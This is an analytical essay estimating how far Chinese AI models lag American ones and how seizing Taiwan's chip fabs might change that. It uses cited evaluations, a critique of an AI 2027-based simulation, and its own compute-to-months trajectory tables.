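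The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a similar method. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese models in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. DeepSeek itself concedes a lag of three to six months in its V4 paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

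Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came closer than most to the American frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that it matched where that frontier had been 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Extrapolating from the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, scaling01 expected China to take longer to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, almost nine months from its April release, because Mythos was an unusually large step. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

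The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3 did well on coding but much worse at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A small gap in scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, does not show how long China would need to catch up with the US. The Next Web (2026) relays a Stanford finding, based on these scores, that the gap had shrunk to 2.7% by March. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. In Stanford's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so the percentage difference between the scores means little. If the scores work like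 chess ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

### The forecast without Taiwan

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. It calculates that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a lead of about 3.25 months.

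The measured lag is half as long. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months this way. ChinaTalk suspects that following close behind saves them slightly more time than that, because they can also buy training data cheaply once American labs have finished with it and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

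Washington and the American labs are now trying to close these channels. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Together with the November rules on rented chips, these efforts could widen the lag even if nothing happens in Taiwan. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. Tencent's president has already told analysts that the company will train its Hunyuan models more slowly, according to Mint.

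Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, says the lag could almost double without distillation. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but the lower end of its range is close to the institute's 13 months.

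The forecast for the 2030s depends on whether China can expand its own chip production. The Center for Technology and Statecraft projects a hundredfold gap in chip output by the mid-2030s if exports of chipmaking tools stop now. If total compute followed the same ratio and the institute's rate still held in ten years, Chinese models would lag by about 22 months, or 11 if Chinese labs still recovered half of that lag by copying.

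A less strict policy would leave a smaller gap. Rhodium Group's range for the American compute lead in 2030, from 3 to 1 up to 17 to 1, translates to a gap of 5 to 13 months, before counting any copying. The American Enterprise Institute expects China's existing lithography machines to print millions of high-end dies in 2026, so output could grow quickly if memory supply caught up. But AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that without good DUV machines of its own, China can expand its most advanced production only by importing them, and the Dutch government controls those imports.

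Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Beijing's plan as "fast follow," which means limiting the lag in models to one or two years while spending ten years catching up in chips. The plan is going well by that standard, so Beijing may feel less need to seize Taiwan's fabs than chip counts alone would suggest.

### What turns compute into capability

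Developers can use extra chips to train larger models. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the largest training runs have used 4.2 times more compute each year since 2018. However, pretraining now uses only a small part of the leading labs' compute. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. In the same estimates, the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from about 5% to 55%.

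Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model has to attempt each problem many times, so a shortage of chips should hurt most there. It also depends on well-designed tasks with answers that a program can check, and Qian reports that the Chinese industry producing them is at a very early stage. Taiwanese chips would not directly help that industry develop.

AI labs use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds this is also true of the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Extra chips would therefore help Chinese researchers even if they never trained a much larger model.

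Those experiments lead to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute. The AI 2027 scenario attributes about half of past progress to such methods and half to more compute. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find new methods faster, although a shortage may force researchers to be inventive, and DeepSeek has published efficient methods that others have adopted. OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. Some methods also save more compute at larger scales, so they help labs with many chips more.

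Methods spread quickly once a rival shows they work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Copying methods helps Chinese labs catch up, but American labs read Chinese papers too, so Epoch AI doubts that it could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, mostly helps developers that are behind. A small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, Hindustan Times reports. When Chinese developers distill American models, the American companies' chips produce the answers, which leaves the Chinese developers' chips free for other work (CNAS, 2026). According to 80,000 Hours, distillation helps Chinese companies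 as much as having four times as many chips.

That comparison gives an idea of how much redirection would help. Quadrupling the 4.6 million H100e that Chinese developers now have would take another 13.8 million, about a year of Taiwan's output at half the normal rate. A war could make the American labs cut off their Chinese users completely, and China would then need roughly that much extra compute just to maintain its current position.

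Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distillation mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models. If Beren is right, Chinese labs already do more of the work themselves than the institute's estimate implies, and extra chips would help them more.

ByteDance is trying to do without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that distillation could help the company close the gap but would hardly let it pull ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it was avoiding the technique. A company that wants to lead eventually has to find new methods itself, and it needs its own compute to do that.

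AI systems can also do part of the research. A lab with more chips can run more copies of its best model to write code, design experiments and check results. In April, Epoch AI called the gains noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. Whoever has the most installed compute and the best models when that happens will benefit most. If it happens in 2027 or 2028, Taiwanese chips that reach China in 2029 may come too late to close the gap.

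More chips would leave some other shortages in place, such as staff. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, Qian reports, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. But they stay partly because they have more compute in America, so a large supply of chips in China might slowly bring some of them back.

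### A simulation built on AI 2027

One online simulation tries to quantify the effects of a war over Taiwan. It uses the companies and starting figures from AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. OpenBrain represents the leading American developer and DeepCent the leading Chinese one. In May 2025, OpenBrain performs 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent 7.2 × 10²⁵, a ratio of about 9 to 1. OpenBrain's compute then grows about 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold.

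The simulation assumes that a war destroys Taiwan's output, so China captures none of it. The compute OpenBrain adds each month falls by a factor of 18, while DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Each government also merges its leading companies, which multiplies both OpenBrain's and DeepCent's compute by 2.5. In January 2027, DeepCent steals OpenBrain's model and catches up.

A developer's progress P is the sum over time of some function of its compute C. The simulation tries two versions:

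P = ∫ √C dt  or  P = ∫ C dt

In the square-root version, four times the compute doubles the speed of progress. This is based on AI 2027's estimate that compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, so making algorithmic progress four times as fast would roughly double total progress. The simulation applies the same relationship to compute without further argument. In the second version, progress is proportional to compute, which suits a world where AI does the research and more chips mean more AI researchers.

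| Version | Date of war | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | March 2026 | American lead shrinks to three months |
| Square root | November 2026 | American lead shrinks to eight months |
| Proportional | March 2026 | Both sides have done the same amount of computing after 37 months |
| Proportional | November 2026 | Both sides have done the same amount of computing after 41 months |

All four results assume the theft. Without it, the United States keeps its lead in the square-root version. If the American companies don't merge after a November war, the two sides are level after 33 months in the proportional version. Both dates have passed without a war, so the results are useful only as a test of the method.

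The printed formula starts OpenBrain at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations a month, a tenth of the figure in the code. The code must be right, because the formula would put OpenBrain behind DeepCent from the beginning and the published results for a November war match the code. The simulation also dates the 41st month to December 2028, although 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028.

A much larger problem is the assumption that Chinese compute grows fivefold a year. Chinese developers went from about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 4.6 million in 2026, a rise of about 60%. The Institute for Progress expects 8.8 million in 2027, 1.9 times the 2026 figure. McGuire forecast that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027, with newer chips no more powerful than the older ones. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027,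 projected that China's share of world compute would stay at about 15% through 2027.

In a war, growth would be even slower. Chinese developers would lose their rented chips and most imports. Domestic plants could add 500,000 H100e in the first year, which would raise the remaining stock by only 14%.

The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. In the code for the scenario where war begins in November, DeepCent's monthly compute overtakes OpenBrain's by December 2027. If DeepCent's compute growth drops to 1.9-fold per year once the war begins and nothing else changes, its compute never reaches half of OpenBrain's.

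### Converting compute into months

The square-root rule can still give a rough idea of how fast China might catch up. If Chinese developers were six months behind American ones and advancing at the same pace, doubling the compute they would otherwise have had would raise their pace by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. They would then gain 0.41 months on the Americans every month and, if the American pace did not change, close the gap in 6 ÷ 0.41, or about 15 months. If progress were proportional to compute, they would close it in six months.

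This works only if China's compute stays at double its normal level. A one-time delivery of 4.6 million H100e would double the present stock, but a year later China would have had 8.8 million anyway, so the delivery would increase its stock by only about half.

Ordinary growth would take about 2.5 years to increase compute tenfold, at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI finds for newly sold chips (log 10 ÷ log 2.5). Chinese developers would get the same increase from about a year and a half of Taiwan's full output.

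At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold rise in compute would move Chinese models ahead by only about 11 months. The gain would fall short of 2.5 years because developers would also find better methods over 2.5 ordinary years, which extra chips would not provide.

The institute's rate agrees quite well with the figures for training runs. At 4.2-fold growth a year, training compute doubles every 5.8 months. If compute accounts for half of progress, each doubling is worth 2.9 months of progress, or about 4.5 months using the slower growth of chip sales instead.

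Both versions of the simulation imply a much larger effect. When two developers' compute grows steadily at the same rate, both formulas predict a lag equal to the time the follower's compute takes to reach the leader's current level. With the present ratio of almost 8 to 1 and growth of 2.5-fold a year, the predicted lag is more than two years. The measured lag is six or seven months, so the simulation leaves out much of what keeps Chinese models close and probably exaggerates how much extra chips would help them.

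All these conversion rates could be wrong. Khan told ChinaTalk that it is not well understood how much of the American lead comes from larger models and how much Chinese companies gain from distillation or reinforcement learning.

### Three trajectories

The trajectories below are original calculations, not published forecasts. They assume, purely for the arithmetic, that Beijing takes control at the start of 2027. They also assume that the lag is proportional to the number of doublings between American and Chinese compute:

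lag in months = 2.2 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

With a factor of 2.2, the formula gives today's lag of about 6.5 months at today's ratio of 35 million to 4.6 million H100e. This factor assumes that Chinese labs keep copying American models as much as they do now. If they could no longer do so, the factor would be 4.4, to match the institute's figure of 13 months.

American developers would lose nearly all their Taiwanese supply in each case. They would add 2.5 million H100e in 2027 and, by assumption, 5 million in 2028 as plants elsewhere expanded. Chinese developers would lose their rented chips, which would leave them with 3.5 million, and their own plants would add 0.5 million in 2027 and 0.7 million in 2028. The trajectories differ only in what the fabs deliver to China:

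- **Idle fabs:** nothing before 2029.
- **Partial restart:** a tenth of Taiwan's 2026 output, or 2.7 million H100e a year, from the start of 2028.
- **Near-intact transfer:** half of that output, or 13.5 million H100e a year, from the start of 2027.

| Trajectory | End of | Chinese compute (H100e) | American lead in compute | Lag if copying continues (months) | Lag if copying stops (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
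| Idle fabs | 2027 | 4.0 million | 9.4 to 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Idle fabs | 2028 | 4.7 million | 9.0 to 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Partial restart | 2028 | 7.4 million | 5.7 to 1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Near-intact transfer | 2027 | 17.5 million | 2.1 to 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Near-intact transfer | 2028 | 31.7 million | 1.3 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

These lags would appear in finished models three to eight months later, because developers first have to tune their clusters and then train and test the models. The results for the end of 2027 therefore describe models released around mid-2028.

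With **idle fabs**, the most likely outcome of a war, the lag barely changes as long as Chinese labs can still copy. However, the table measures the lag in months of progress at the normal rate, and progress would be slower. By the end of 2027, American developers would have 37.5 million H100e instead of 83 million. By the square-root rule, both they and Chinese developers would advance at about two-thirds of their usual speed. China would wait longer for better models without closing the gap.

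Copying would probably become harder in a war, so Chinese models' lag could grow towards 14 months. The increase would be gradual because Chinese developers would keep the models and data they already had. If foreign suppliers eventually returned, the first large models trained on new Taiwanese chips would appear between 2029 and early 2032.

In a **partial restart**, new chips would start arriving between August 2027 and September 2028 if the fabs stopped completely during a coerced takeover. The first large models trained on them would follow between early 2028 and late 2029. China would be about a month and a half closer to the frontier than with idle fabs, but only one month closer than it is today. Older production lines could have a similar effect after a war, since a captured 7-nanometre line could supply about 2 million H100e a year.

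A **near-intact transfer** would change much more. The first models could be ready between July 2027 and March 2028, if China had enough data centres. Half of Taiwan's chip output would need about 11.5 gigawatts of power, slightly more than Chinese companies might add in a year. The square-root rule gives a lag of about a month and a half at the end of 2027, not counting training time. A calculation from the institute's 16 to 1 ratio gives 3.5 months.

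China would overtake the United States only if it got almost all of Taiwan's chip output. With the full output from the start of 2027, Chinese developers would have about 59 million H100e by the end of 2028, which would put them a month ahead of American developers under the formula. But those chips would need about 3.1 billion GB of high-bandwidth memory a year, nearly all that the world made in 2026. China might also find leading harder than catching up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed, and American labs could begin to copy Chinese models.

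The effect of each assumption is easiest to see by changing one at a time in the near-intact transfer, for which the formula gives a lag of 2.4 months at the end of 2027:

| Change | Lag at the end of 2027 (months) |
|---|---|
| Deliveries start a year later | 7.2 |
| China has only its own high-bandwidth memory | about 6.5 |
| Fabs deliver a tenth of normal output | 5.5 |
| Chinese labs can no longer copy American models | 4.9 |
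| American developers keep their normal supply of new chips | 4.9 |
| American developers add 1 million H100e instead of 2.5 million | 2.3 |
| Fabs deliver their full normal output | 0.6 |

The gain depends most on how many finished chips reach China in the first year. Delays, memory shortages or low output could each remove most of the gain. The table assumes that Chinese memory production in 2027 will fall between the 2026 and 2028 forecasts, enough to complete about a million H100e. Half of Taiwan's output would need around 50 times as much memory as Chinese makers can supply in 2026.

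The lag also depends on American developers losing their Taiwanese chips, and would be twice as long if they kept their normal supply. In the first year, the number of chips they could still get from plants elsewhere would make little difference, because their existing stock is so large. It would matter more with each year that the Taiwanese fabs did not supply them.

Automated AI research could change all of these numbers. If AI systems did most of the research by 2028, progress might depend more directly on compute, as in the simulation's second version. If Taiwan's fabs were idle, the United States would then have nine times as much compute for research as China and could quickly widen its lead. If the fabs passed to China nearly intact, the United States would have about twice as much as China at the end of 2027 and only a third more a year later.
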